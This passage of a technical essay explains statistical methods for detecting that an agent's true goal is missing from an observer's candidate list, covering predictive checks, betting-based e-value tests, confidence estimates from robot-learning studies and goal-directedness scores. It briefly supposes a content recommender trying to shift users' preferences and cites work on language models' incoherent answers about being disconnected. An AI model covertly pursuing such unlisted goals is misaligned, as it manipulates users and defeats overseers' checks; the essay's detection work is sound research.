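   where z_k(a, τ) is the score of the first τ actions, τ runs from 1 to t, and the weights w_k are all 1/K. It computes the same statistic for each simulated record.
5. It fits a skew-normal distribution to the N simulated values.
6. It computes a p-value for the real record from the fitted curve, and rejects the hypothesis if p is below 0.01.

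The second step deals with the fact that an agent's choices depend on history. Each time the simulated agent chooses, it starts from the real history rather than from its own earlier choices, so its choices remain comparable with the real ones.

The skew-normal distribution is a bell curve with an extra parameter that lets it lean to one side. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy prove that the fluctuations of T eventually become normal if the scores are bounded, but early in an interaction they can be heavily skewed. After 10 steps in one example, the skew-normal curve fit the true distribution closely, while a normal curve would have fit badly. The algorithm refits the curve less often as actions accumulate.

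The algorithm approximates the p-value by dividing the height of the fitted curve at the observed value by its height at the peak, rather than using the area in the tail. For a normal curve, this ratio falls below 0.01 at about 3.03 standard deviations from the mean, where the usual two-sided p-value is 0.0024. In a single check, the 0.01 threshold is therefore stricter than its nominal value.

### The three scores

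Here p_τ(a) is the probability of action a at step τ under the hypothesis, and a_τ is the action the agent took at that step. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used three scores.

The score z₁ compares the probability of the chosen action with that of the most probable action:

z₁ = (1/t) × Σ_τ p_τ(a_τ) / max_a p_τ(a).

Under "red", a match contributes 1 and a miss contributes 0.05/0.85, or about 0.06. The 18 matches in the 40 varied trials give a z₁ of 0.48, whereas an agent that wanted the red object would average 0.86.

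The score z₂ measures whether the chosen action was about as probable as the actions that the hypothesis would typically produce:

z₂ = (1/t) × Σ_τ [1 − Σ_a p_τ(a) × |p_τ(a_τ) − p_τ(a)|].

A match contributes 0.88 and a miss 0.32, so the 40 trials give 0.57 where "red" predicts 0.80.

The score z₃ ignores the order of events. If F(a) is the share of steps at which the agent took action a, then

z₃ = Σ_a min(F(a), (1/t) × Σ_τ p_τ(a)).

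z₃ measures the overlap between how often the agent took each action and how often the hypothesis predicts that action on average. Suppose four objects stand in four places, and each action is going to one of those places. If the red object stands in each place ten times in 40 trials, "red" predicts a quarter of the choices for each place. If the agent actually wants the object nearest the door, and that object also stands in each place ten times, the agent will go to each place about a quarter of the time. z₃ is then close to 1, its maximum, although the agent does not want the red object.

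The other two scores, z₁ and z₂, can also fail to reject a wrong hypothesis. If a hypothesis predicts purely random choice, all actions are equally probable, so both scores are exactly 1 for every possible record and can't reject it, however purposeful the agent is. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy want each score to be highest, on average, for the true hypothesis, and they say z₁ generally has this property. The random-choice hypothesis is a counterexample, since its z₁ of 1 exceeds the 0.86 that "red" would average even if it were true. The algorithm can still use z₁ because it compares each hypothesis's score only with scores from simulations of that same hypothesis.

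Averaging over τ in the test statistic also has the side effect of giving early actions more weight, because an early action enters the scores of nearly all the partial records and a late one enters only a few. With z₁ or z₂, after 10,000 steps, the first action has about 14 times the weight of the 5,000th. A system that changed its goal halfway through would therefore take longer to fail the test than if every action counted equally.

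### Results with random and adaptive agents

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy first simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, for each of 2, 10 and 20 available actions. Each agent followed a sequence of randomly drawn action probabilities, regardless of what happened in the interaction. The hypothesis was the agent's true behaviour in half the interactions and a different random sequence in the other half. They measured accuracy as the share of time steps at which the algorithm correctly rejected a false hypothesis or kept a true one.

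Accuracy was often close to 100%, and with most scores it did not fall as the number of actions grew. But with z₃ alone, the algorithm rarely rejected false hypotheses. Over many steps, any two random behaviours use all the actions about equally often, so z₃ could not distinguish them. Adding z₁ solved the problem. Adding only z₂ also helped, but with 20 actions the algorithm then needed much more evidence. Fifty simulated records were enough in all these settings, and using 100 brought little or no gain.

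These results measure accuracy per step, so they can understate how often an observer would raise a false alarm during an interaction. If accuracy is 99% for a true hypothesis, the algorithm still rejects it at 100 of the 10,000 steps on average. An observer who acts on the first rejection could therefore raise a false alarm in far more than 1% of interactions. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent should look for another hypothesis, or fall back on a cautious default, if it *persistently* rejects the one it has, but they do not say how long the rejection must last.

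Each action also brought new evidence against the false hypotheses, because they were unrelated to the true goal at every step. This made them easier to refute than a false goal that agrees with the true one in nearly every situation. A second set of experiments came closer to that harder case.

The experiments used 78 games in which two players repeatedly choose between two actions. The players adapted to each other and came from three classes, which were decision trees, small neural networks, and agents that led, followed or punished their partner according to set rules. Each class played 10 interactions of 10,000 steps in every game. The algorithm usually kept true hypotheses, but its accuracy on false ones was mixed. Changing the scores or the number of simulated records made almost no difference.

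The cause was missing evidence. In a decision tree, each branch depends on what the partner did earlier, and a given partner may lead the player down only a few branches. If the hypothesis differs from the player's real tree only on branches the player never reached, the record can't show that the hypothesis is wrong. Likewise, a missing goal can't be detected if it differs from a candidate only in situations that never occur.

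Albrecht and Ramamoorthy then repeated the games with a partner that acted at random. This revealed more branches, and accuracy on false hypotheses rose significantly, especially for the decision trees. But random play reaches some branches very rarely. If a branch can be reached only through one particular sequence of 20 moves, each with two options, a random partner produces that sequence about once in a million attempts. Observers can do better by choosing their probes deliberately.

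Accuracy remained fairly low for the neural networks, partly because two different networks may have almost the same action probabilities. This matters less when checking whether the true goal is missing, since a candidate that matches the agent this closely should pass anyway.

### What later work on agent modelling added

Albrecht and colleagues later applied the test to an observer's beliefs as a whole. At each step they weight the candidates' action probabilities by the current posterior,

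p(a) = Σ P(gₖ | history) × p(a | gₖ, history),

and treat the result as a single hypothesis. This suits an agent that plans with such a mixture and wants to know whether its predictions are sound. To find out whether a goal is missing, observers should still test each candidate separately.

The survey by Albrecht and Stone discusses the algorithm alongside older tests, which compare predicted action probabilities with the frequencies in a window of recent actions. These tests can have the same weakness as z₃ if the predictions vary within the window. The survey also lists problems that remained open. A test can show that a model is wrong, but not why or how to revise it. Exact correctness is probably too strict a standard, and Albrecht and Stone suggest asking instead whether a model is good enough for the task. They also warn that exploratory actions may change the behaviour of the agent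 under study, and that methods for planning such actions become intractable in complex settings.

None of this controls the false alarms that come from repeated looks. For that, statisticians have developed a different kind of test.

### Testing by betting

A gambler who doubts that the agent wants the red object could start with a stake of 1. Before each trial, she spends all her money on a bet whose payoff depends on what the agent does, at odds that would be fair if "red" were true. No strategy can increase her money on average if "red" is true, but a good one can make her rich if it is false, so her wealth measures the evidence against "red".

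Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define an *e-value* as a statistic that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. The gambler's wealth is an e-value after any number of trials. The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that, if the hypothesis is true,

P(the wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the gambler starts with 1 and stops as soon as she has 100. If her chance of reaching 100 were more than 1%, she would leave with more than 1 on average, which is impossible at fair odds. The observers can therefore reject "red" when her money reaches 100, with a false-alarm rate of at most 1%. This holds however often they look, and even if they stop early or continue longer than they had planned. Abraham Wald's sequential tests of the 1940s required a stopping rule fixed in advance. Those tests could also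 end by accepting the hypothesis, whereas the gambler losing her money does not show that the agent wants the red object.

For the four objects, suppose the gambler bets that the agent matches "red" half the time. "Red" gives a match a probability of 0.85, so each match multiplies her stake by 0.5/0.85, about 0.59, and each miss by 0.5/0.15, about 3.33. The odds are fair, because 0.85 × 0.5/0.85 + 0.15 × 0.5/0.15 = 1. After 18 matches and 22 misses she has

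(0.5/0.85)¹⁸ × (0.5/0.15)²² ≈ 2.3 × 10⁷,

far past the rejection line of 100. At this rate of misses the stake grows by about 53% per trial on average, so it would typically have passed the line after a dozen trials or so. If the agent had wanted the red object and matched it 34 times, she would have had only 0.00002 left.

The method also works when the agent's behaviour depends on history, because the odds on each trial only have to be fair given everything that has happened up to then. The observers may even use earlier results to choose the next layout, provided they place the bet before the agent acts.

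To test the whole candidate set, the observers run one betting game against each goal and use the smallest stake. The same bet turns a stake of 1 into about 7.5 × 10¹¹ against "nearest to the agent" and 2.4 × 10¹³ against "largest". The smallest of the three stakes, 2.3 × 10⁷ against "red", is still large enough for them to reject the set. As with the fixed-sample rule for rejecting a set, the test needs no correction for the number of candidates, because if the true goal is listed, the smallest stake cannot exceed the stake against it.

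### Choosing the bet

Betting requires an alternative, but the alternative can be vague. If someone had thought of "nearest to the door", a bet on that goal would have reached 100 after about four varied trials. The bet on a match rate of 0.5 takes about three times as long, but it only requires someone to suspect that the agent will miss the red object more often than it should.

If the gambler guesses the match rate poorly, she can miss a milder misfit. With 28 matches in 40 trials, the fixed-sample check of "red" has a p-value of 0.012, enough to reject it at α = 0.05. Betting on 0.5 would leave her with 0.66, which is no evidence against "red". Even if she had bet on 0.7, the best rate in hindsight, she would have about 18, still short of the 20 she needs at that level. The betting test has less power than the fixed-sample check because it lets her look at the results at any time.

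Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways to bet without a definite guess. The gambler can spread her stake over many alternatives, or she can estimate the match rate from earlier trials and bet on that. She must avoid estimates of exactly 0 or 1, because a single surprise would then wipe out her stake permanently. In the original 40 trials, a stake spread evenly over all match rates from 0 to 1 would have grown to about 5 million, roughly a quarter of what the well-chosen bet earned.

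Spreading the stake also protects it during uninformative periods. Suppose the agent first goes through 40 training trials in which the red object is always nearest the door, and the agent matches "red" in 34 of them. A gambler who always bets on 0.5 would be down to 0.00002 and would then need about 36 varied trials to reach 100, instead of about 11. The spread stake would still be at 0.14. The gambler does even better if she skips trials where all the candidates agree, because she keeps her full stake for the rest.

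### How the two methods compare

Both methods need a fully specified goal hypothesis, with a fixed value of β, and assume that the observers can calculate the hypothesis's action probabilities from what they have seen. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy leave aside cases where the agent acts on private information that the observers would have to treat as random. A gambler could in principle set odds by averaging over what that information might be, but she would need to know how likely each possibility is.

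The bet is the safer choice for an alarm that someone will act on, because Ville's bound holds exactly after any number of steps and covers all the checks together. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's p-values rely on a fitted curve, and nothing limits how often a long interaction will produce at least one below 0.01.

Both methods take little computation. With 20 actions, three scores and 100 simulated records, one step of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm took less than 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, including the curve fitting. A bet takes one division and one multiplication per candidate. In complex environments, predicting what an agent with a given goal would do is likely to take far more computation than either test.

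An advantage of Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's algorithm is that nobody has to name an alternative. But the scores partly serve as one, because they determine which kinds of misfit the test can detect, as the failure of z₃ shows. A bet makes that choice explicit, and the observers can change the bet between trials as they learn more. They can also run both methods on the same action probabilities, using the scores to look for unexpected patterns and the stake to decide when to reject.

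## Using the fitted noise level as a warning

The checks so far require knowing the agent's reliability, β. "Red" failed because an agent with β = 2.83 that wanted the red object would have picked it about 34 times in 40. Observers rarely know β in advance, so they often estimate it from the same behaviour they use to infer the goal. If they assume the wrong goal, a purposeful agent seems to make many mistakes, and the estimate of β comes out low. A low estimate under every candidate may mean that none of them is the agent's goal. Roboticists have built this warning into machines that learn from people. But the estimate can also hide a missing goal, because nearly any behaviour is unsurprising when β is low.

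### Inferring the goal and β together

Instead of a prior over goals, the observers start with a prior over pairs, each consisting of a goal and a value of β. After each new piece of behaviour u, Bayes' rule gives the updated probability

b′(g, β) = P(u | g, β) × b(g, β) / Σ P(u | g′, β′) × b(g′, β′),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use this update to detect when a person wants something that a robot's candidate goals leave out. They read β as the robot's *situational confidence*, meaning how well a candidate accounts for what the person is doing in the present situation. The robot raises a flag if

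argmax_β b′(β | g) < ε for every goal g,

that is, if the most probable β lies below a threshold ε whichever candidate one assumes.

To apply this to the 40 varied trials with the four objects, suppose the observers allow nine values of β from 0.01 to 100 (the grid Bobu and colleagues used) and give all 27 pairs of goal and β the same prior. The most probable β is then 1 under "red", 0.3 under "nearest to the agent" and 0.01 under "largest". If the agent had matched "red" 34 times, the most probable β under "red" would have been 3. Any threshold between 1 and 3 would therefore flag the real record but not the record of an agent that wants the red object.

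Joint inference also removes much of the false certainty. The posterior for "red" falls from 0.99999996 with β fixed at 2.83 to 0.86 on the grid, because most of the probability now lies at β = 1 or below, where an extra match multiplies a candidate's likelihood by at most 2.7 instead of 17. At β = 0, all the candidates would predict random choice, and the observers would keep their prior.

The candidates' β values can be compared only if their rewards are on the same scale. Bobu and colleagues describe a goal by a list of weights θ on features Φ, such as the distance from a table, and make the probability of a movement proportional to exp(−β × θ·Φ). Doubling the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so a candidate could have a low β just because its weights are large. Bobu and colleagues therefore require the squares of each candidate's weights to add up to 1. The four-object candidates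 are also on the same scale, since each gives one object a reward of 1 and the others 0.

Even when the length of the weights is fixed, β depends on the units of the features. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes the feature 100 times larger and the fitted β 100 times smaller. The threshold therefore has to suit the task, and Bobu and colleagues suggest setting it with a few simulated movements whose goals are known.

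### Experiments with a robot arm

The idea of treating β as confidence came from work on robots that have to avoid pedestrians. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, assumed that a pedestrian walks more or less efficiently towards one of several known locations. If her steps are improbable under that model, the robot lowers β, and its predictions spread over more of the paths she might take. A robot that plans around these predictions leaves her more room, without having to determine whether she is heading for an unlisted place or just wandering.

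Bobu and colleagues extended the method to robots that learn what they themselves should do. In their experiments on demonstrations, 12 people guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot's candidate goals combined three features: efficient motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Each feature could have a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rescaling the weights left 19 distinct goals. The researchers used 1,500 sampled movements to approximate the range of movements a person could have made.

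The researchers first asked the participants to keep the cup away from the laptop. The robot had a feature for this. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave a high β to the correct weights, but in the other two the cup came too close to the laptop. When the researchers combined all 12, the robot still inferred the correct goal, but the two poor demonstrations lowered the most probable β to about 1, compared with 100 for a good single demonstration. A threshold set on single demonstrations could therefore raise a false alarm on the combined demonstrations.

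Next, the participants kept the cup away from their own bodies, but none of the robot's features measured that distance. After one demonstration, the posterior showed the pattern that the flag should detect. It was spread about evenly over the 19 goals and concentrated on low values of β. Combining all 12 demonstrations put even more of the probability on the lowest values.

A third set of demonstrations showed how a listed goal can look like a missing one. The participants tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot added up the cup's distance from the table at every point, so the best movement went straight down and then along the tabletop. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, which seemed more natural to them. A single demonstration gave no clear peak at any goal, although all 12 together identified the correct one with a reasonably high β.

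People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. Updating beliefs about every goal and every β takes too long in this case, so Bobu and colleagues estimate β from the person's effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here u is the push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. Pushing straight down lowers the cup efficiently, so it gives a high β̂. A sideways push that happens to lower the cup gives a low β̂, because a much smaller push would have lowered it just as far. This estimate addresses the case in the 2018 paper by Bobu and colleagues, where the robot took a push away from the person's body as a request to move closer to the table.

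To test the estimate, the researchers asked another 12 people each to correct the arm's distance from the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. They then computed β̂ for different sets of features that the robot might have known about. β̂ was significantly higher when the person was correcting a known feature (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017), but the effect was small. That F value corresponds to about 2% of the variation that the analysis had left to explain. Corrections of unknown features gave values near zero, while those of known features gave widely varying values because some people pushed more skilfully than others. The result is a difference in averages, so a single low β̂ is weak evidence that a feature is missing.

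The final experiment tested whether the estimate is useful in practice. Twelve new participants corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. One version of the robot learned fully from every push. The other reduced its learning when β̂ suggested that the push concerned a feature it didn't have. The researchers measured regret, the distance between the features of the robot's movement and those of the desired movement. When the robot lacked the feature that people were correcting, estimating β significantly lowered regret (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, regret did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.9991).

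Participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated β, but did not rate the robot significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. This makes sense, because a low β helps keep the robot from learning the wrong goal but doesn't identify what the person wants.

### A confident inference of the wrong goal

In one experiment, Bobu and colleagues again asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Several of the resulting movements also kept the cup well away from the laptop, so the robot gave them a high β under the goal of avoiding the laptop. No threshold would have helped, because the wrong goal explained the behaviour as well as a correct one would have.

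The same failure occurs in the training trials with the four objects, where the red object is always nearest the door. If an agent picks that object in 34 of 40 trials, its fitted β is 2.83 under both "red" and its true goal. A low β can reveal a missing goal only if the agent has done something that the candidates do not predict.

Some participants did provide such evidence by ignoring the laptop and taking the shortest path that avoided their bodies. These movements gave low values of β under every candidate. With all 12 demonstrations combined, the goal of avoiding the laptop still had a slightly higher β than the other goals, but a lower β than when people really were trying to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues consider this kind of confusion the biggest limitation of their method, and expect it to be worse with larger candidate sets because these can explain more behaviour. They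 propose using more varied data to reduce it.

### Handing control back to the person

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, apply the idea to shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps with whatever it infers she is trying to do. If her goal is not on its list, its help gets in her way. Their robot estimates a separate β for each known goal:

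β̂ = t × k / (2 × excess cost).

Here t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of dimensions of each action. The excess cost is the cost so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from the current position, minus the lowest cost of the whole task. Suppose each step costs 1 and the best route to a known goal takes 10 steps. If the arm is still 8 steps away after taking 6, the excess is 4, and for two-dimensional steps β̂ is 12/8 = 1.5. Dividing the excess by the number of steps matters because even a good operator wastes more movement the longer she works. Zurek and colleagues also put a prior on β, which adds a constant to the denominator and keeps the estimate finite when there is no excess.

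The robot then gives the person a share min(1, 1/β̂) of the control, using the β̂ of the most likely goal. She has two thirds of the control when β̂ = 1.5 and all of it when β̂ is 1 or below. If β̂ is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot asks her to demonstrate the new task, learns a cost function from the demonstrations and adds it to its list.

In one simulated test, the arm moved efficiently towards an object that was not on the list. The normalised posterior for one of the listed objects rose quickly to 1, because the other listed object explained the movement even less well. An assistance rule based on that posterior would have taken all control away from the person. β̂ stayed low for both listed objects, because the movement was not an efficient way to reach either of them, and the rule based on β̂ would have left the person in full control.

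Eleven people then operated the simulated arm with a keyboard. When their goal was on the list, the confidence-based robot helped about as well as an earlier method that increases assistance as the arm approaches a predicted goal. When the goal was missing, people made smaller errors (p = 0.005) and needed fewer key presses (p = 0.0005) than with the earlier method. As intended, the robot performed much as if it gave no help until it had learned the new task. Zurek and colleagues note that a very clumsy operator with a listed goal could look like someone attempting a new task.

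*Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025) has the robot build its list of possible targets from a camera image, including objects nobody entered in advance. Each target's score is 0.3 times the agreement between the person's command and a direct move towards the target, plus 0.7 times a term that grows as the arm gets closer. The scores need not add up to 1, so all of them can be low. But an object gets a high score even when the arm is only passing close to it, and a list of objects still leaves out tasks such as pouring.

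*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) applies confidence-aware prediction of people's behaviour to robot navigation and speeds up the Bayesian inference with hardware acceleration.

*Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (Du, Bowman and Zhang, 2026) bases a robot's assistance on two kinds of confidence. A vision-language model estimates which of a fixed list of instructions the person is trying to carry out. A separate measure estimates how reliably the robot can carry out that instruction, using how much its planned movements vary when it generates several from the same observation. Twelve people succeeded in 92% of trials with this system, 83% when they steered the robot without help, and 44% when assistance depended only on confidence in the inferred instruction.

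The confidence in the instruction always sums to 1 across the list, so it cannot by itself show that the person's task is missing. The experiment's unfamiliar trials used different objects but the same kinds of task. Du and colleagues call their second measure β, but it measures the robot's competence, not the person's rationality.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A low β can mean that the agent has some other goal, or that it has no goal and acts at random. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how much a goal helps to predict an agent's behaviour. They describe goals by utility functions, which play the same role as the reward functions used so far. For a known utility function U, the maximum entropy goal-directedness of an agent is

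MEG = max_β E[Σ (ln P(a | U, β) − ln(1/n))],

where n is the number of options at each decision and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. P(a | U, β) is the Boltzmann probability of the action the agent actually took. In problems with many steps it comes from a version of the rule that expects the agent to make errors later too. The score is the improvement in average log-probability over random guessing, at the β that predicts best.

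In the paper's example, a mouse walks towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time and away from it otherwise. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting β is ln 2, about 0.69, which makes the model predict 80% too. The model's average log-probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walked towards the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for two options.

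Multiplying a utility function by 2 halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged, so we can compare goals by their scores without fixing the length of their weight vectors. The score is zero for an agent that acts at random, and for any utility that the agent's actions cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues allow β to be negative, so an agent that reliably avoids the cheese scores as high as one that reliably gets it.

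For four objects, the maximum score is ln 4, or 1.39 per trial. In the 40 varied trials, "red" scores 0.09, "nearest to the agent" 0.006 and "largest" 0. The missing goal would score 0.80 with its expected 34 matches. From the three low scores alone, the observers could conclude that none of the three goals predicts much, but not that another goal would do better.

Researchers often have no specific utility function in mind. For example, they might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences but not know in which direction. In such cases, MacDermott and colleagues specify which variables the goal may concern and search a class of utility functions over them, such as those a neural network can represent. The class receives the score of its highest-scoring member.

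A low score for the class is stronger evidence than low scores for three listed goals, because it indicates that no utility function in the class predicts the behaviour much better than chance. The agent may still be pursuing something that the chosen variables do not measure. The search may also have missed the best utility function, since training a neural network can end in a local optimum. In that case, the computed score is only a lower bound on the class's true score.

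Adding more variables to the class does not solve this. If those variables include the agent's own actions, a flexible enough class will contain a utility function that rewards exactly what the agent did, so any agent that never varies its choices will get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise against measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it produces.

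A high score does not show that a goal is the true one either. In the training trials, "red" scores 0.80, the same as "nearest to the door". MacDermott and colleagues found a wrong goal that scored higher than the true one in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. With a single goal square, the optimal agent scored 37.8 for the true reward and an average of 34.3 for the utility functions the search found. When the researchers widened the goal region to four squares, the score for the true reward fell to 18.9, but the search found utility functions that scored 35.4.

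The reason is that the optimal agent always went to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this behaviour more sharply than the true reward, which is the same for all four squares. In another experiment, the agent took a random action 10% of the time. The true reward scored only 2.4, compared with 26.1 for the best utilities from the search. This is probably because, under the Boltzmann rule, an agent is less likely to make harmful errors, such as stepping off the cliff, than harmless ones, but this agent chose its random actions regardless of harm.

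### How a free β absorbs the misfit

If the observers fit β and then run a predictive check with the fitted value, a wrong goal can pass. The method that MacDermott and colleagues use to find the best β shows why. It moves β up or down according to the slope of the average log-probability, which is

E_agent[U] − E_model[U],

the difference between the average utility that the real agent obtains and the average that the model obtains with the current β. The search stops when the two are equal. Whatever the candidate goal, a model with the best finite β therefore collects as much utility on average as the real agent. A check that compares average utility can no longer fail on the record used for fitting.

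With one point for each red object, the average utility is the share of matches. The agent matched "red" in 18 of 40 trials, or 45%. Solving exp(β)/(exp(β) + 3) = 0.45 gives β = 0.90. "Red" now predicts the observed 18 matches, with a standard deviation of 3.1. At β = 2.83, the same record was about 7 standard deviations too low.

The other candidates pass too. "Nearest to the agent" predicts its 12 observed matches when β = 0.25, and "largest" predicts the 10 observed for it when β = 0. The observers can reject the candidate set only if every candidate fails, so a free β can prevent the alarm.

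Holding out trials does not prevent this. Suppose the observers fit β on 20 trials in which the agent picked the red object 9 times, then test it on another 20. "Red" predicts about 9 matches in the second set, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and the observers will find about 9. A holdout check detects models that fit only the peculiarities of one sample, but the fitted β also works outside the sample because the agent picks the red object about 45% of the time in layouts like these. If the layouts changed so that the red object was never nearest the door, the agent would pick it about 5% of the time and the prediction would fail.

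Showing the agent each layout twice still reveals the misfit. If its goal were "red" with β = 0.90, the agent would make the same choice both times in about 30% of layouts. The real agent does so in 73%, because when it appears to make an error, it usually chooses the object nearest the door. No value of β makes "red" fit both this rate of repeated choices and the number of matches.

### A benchmark for competence

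The fall in β from 2.83 to 0.90 is a warning only if the observers know what β should have been, because a β of 0.90 also describes an agent that wants the red object but often fails to pick it.

Here the fitted β contains no more information than the number of matches. It falls below 2.1 exactly when the agent has 29 or fewer matches, which is also when the original check rejected "red" at the 5% level. Flagging a fitted β below 2.1 is therefore the same test, and it relies on the same assumption that an agent that wanted the red object would have a β of 2.83.

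A rough benchmark can be enough to reject all three candidates. Suppose the observers know only that the agent would get its favoured object at least 60% of the time, which corresponds to a β of at least 1.5. They can test "red" at β = 1.5, the value in this range that fits the record best. The probability of 18 or fewer matches is then 0.039, so "red" still fails at the 5% level. The other two candidates have fewer matches, so they fail as well.

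The training trials can supply such a benchmark. All the candidates and the true goal predict the same choices there, so the fitted β is the same whichever one the observers assume. If the agent picked the shared object in 34 of 40 training trials, the observers know how reliable it was in those trials without knowing its goal. They can then compare 34 matches in 40 with 18 in 40, a difference of 3.75 standard deviations even if they treat the agent's underlying reliability as unknown. This comparison assumes that the agent is as competent in the varied layouts as it was in training.

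It also helps to know how difficult the task is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an *intention quotient*, which compares an agent's probability of achieving a stated goal with the lowest and highest probabilities that any available way of acting could give:

ρ = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min).

A quotient near 1 means the agent does almost as well as possible. If the red object is behind a locked door in half the trials, the best agent can reach it only half the time, so a match rate of 45% gives a quotient of 0.9. If the agent can always reach or avoid the object, the same rate gives 0.45. When the agent's actions make little difference to the outcome, *Towards Responsible AI* treats the evidence as insufficient to judge the agent's intention. The quotient accounts for the difficulty of the task, but it compares the agent with the best possible one, and the observed agent may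 be less capable.

If that agent can follow instructions, observers can measure its competence by giving it an explicit goal, such as fetching a named object in the same varied layouts, and recording how often it succeeds. Bobu and colleagues similarly calibrated their estimates for physical corrections by telling people which feature to correct and recording the resulting β̂. If the agent fetches a named object 85% of the time but picks the red one only 45% of the time when left to itself, clumsiness is a poor explanation of the difference. The cause could still be a wrong model of how the agent chooses rather than a missing goal, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish the two.

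## Telling a missing goal from other causes of misfit

"Red" failed its check on the 40 varied trials with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, so something in that hypothesis is wrong, though not necessarily the goal. To predict 34 matches, the observers also had to assume that the agent follows the Boltzmann rule with a β of 2.83, knows where the four objects are, can reach all of them, and wants the same thing in the last trial as in the first. The failed check doesn't show which part of the hypothesis is false. In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem made the same point about experiments in physics.

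An agent that wants the red object can still fail the check for "red". It may err at random, plan badly, lack a skill, know more or less than the observers think, have fewer options, or change its goal partway. The system may also have no goal at all. Observers have to rule out these causes before concluding that a goal is missing, and no single test rules out all of them.

### Random error and the repeat test

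Suppose the agent wants the red object but is much less reliable than the observers assumed. Fitting the match rate to the record gives 0.45, which leaves a probability of about 0.183 for each of the other three objects. If the errors are random, an error in one run doesn't help predict the error in the next. The observers can test this by rerunning the 22 layouts where the agent didn't pick the red object and counting how often it picks the same wrong object again. If the errors are random, they should see about 4 repeats (22 × 0.183). Eight or more repeats would reject random error at the 5% level (p = 0.035).

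A stable unlisted goal would produce far more repeats. If the agent chose the object it wanted in all 22 misses, it would pick the same object again about 19 times (22 × 0.85 = 18.7). But some of the misses were probably slips, which rarely repeat. If the agent wants the object nearest the door, on average 17 of the 22 misses would be choices of that object and 5 would be slips. This lowers the expected number of repeats to about 15 (17 × 0.85 + 5 × 0.05 = 14.7). The probability that random error would produce 15 or more repeats is only 4 × 10⁻⁷.

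Rerunning only the failures does not bias the test, because under random error the second choice is independent of the first. But the observers must reproduce the whole room, including features they never thought to record. If someone moved the door between runs, the agent would pick different objects and its choices would look random. The agent must also start with no memory of the first run, since a habit of repeating earlier choices would look like a goal.

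*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated runs to study language models' errors, with at least 30 answers to each question. It splits the error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the target, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance. If the target is "red" and error is measured as squared distance, the door-seeking agent and the unreliable red-seeking agent have the same total error, but variance accounts for about 25% of it in the door-seeking agent and about 63% in the unreliable one.

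The tested models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, became more incoherent the longer they reasoned. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently in nearly every sample, so a single answer to such a question is weak evidence of a goal. A consistent wrong answer doesn't prove a goal either, because a model that has learned a false fact will also repeat it.

### Stable biases and missing skills

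The repeat test separates random errors from systematic ones, but a stable bias would pass it as easily as a stable goal. Suppose the agent wants the red object but takes the first object on its left whenever the red one is on its right. It will make the same mistake each time it faces the same layout, so the observers may count 15 repeats or more.

They can detect this bias by building the mirror image of each layout, door included. Colours, sizes and distances stay the same, so an agent that chooses by any of them will pick the same object as before. But in the mirror image of each miss, the red object is on the left, so the biased agent will take it. The test works even if the observers haven't thought of the door, but they do need to suspect a bias towards one side.

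Planning biases can also involve time. Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong, describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and starts on the last possible day. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never. After six days, a model that assumes rational choice with some random noise assigns a very high probability to Alice not caring about the task. Once she does it, the model's best explanation for the whole sequence is noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it started. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and rewards, never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Moving the deadline to day five would test the procrastination explanation, because a procrastinator would start on day five and someone who didn't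 care wouldn't start at all.

Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who keeps forgetting a password and resetting it. An algorithm that doesn't model forgetting might infer that the person wants to reset passwords. The resets recur and all look alike, so a repeat test would not correct the mistake. Giving the person a password manager would correct it, because the resets would stop once the person no longer had to remember the password.

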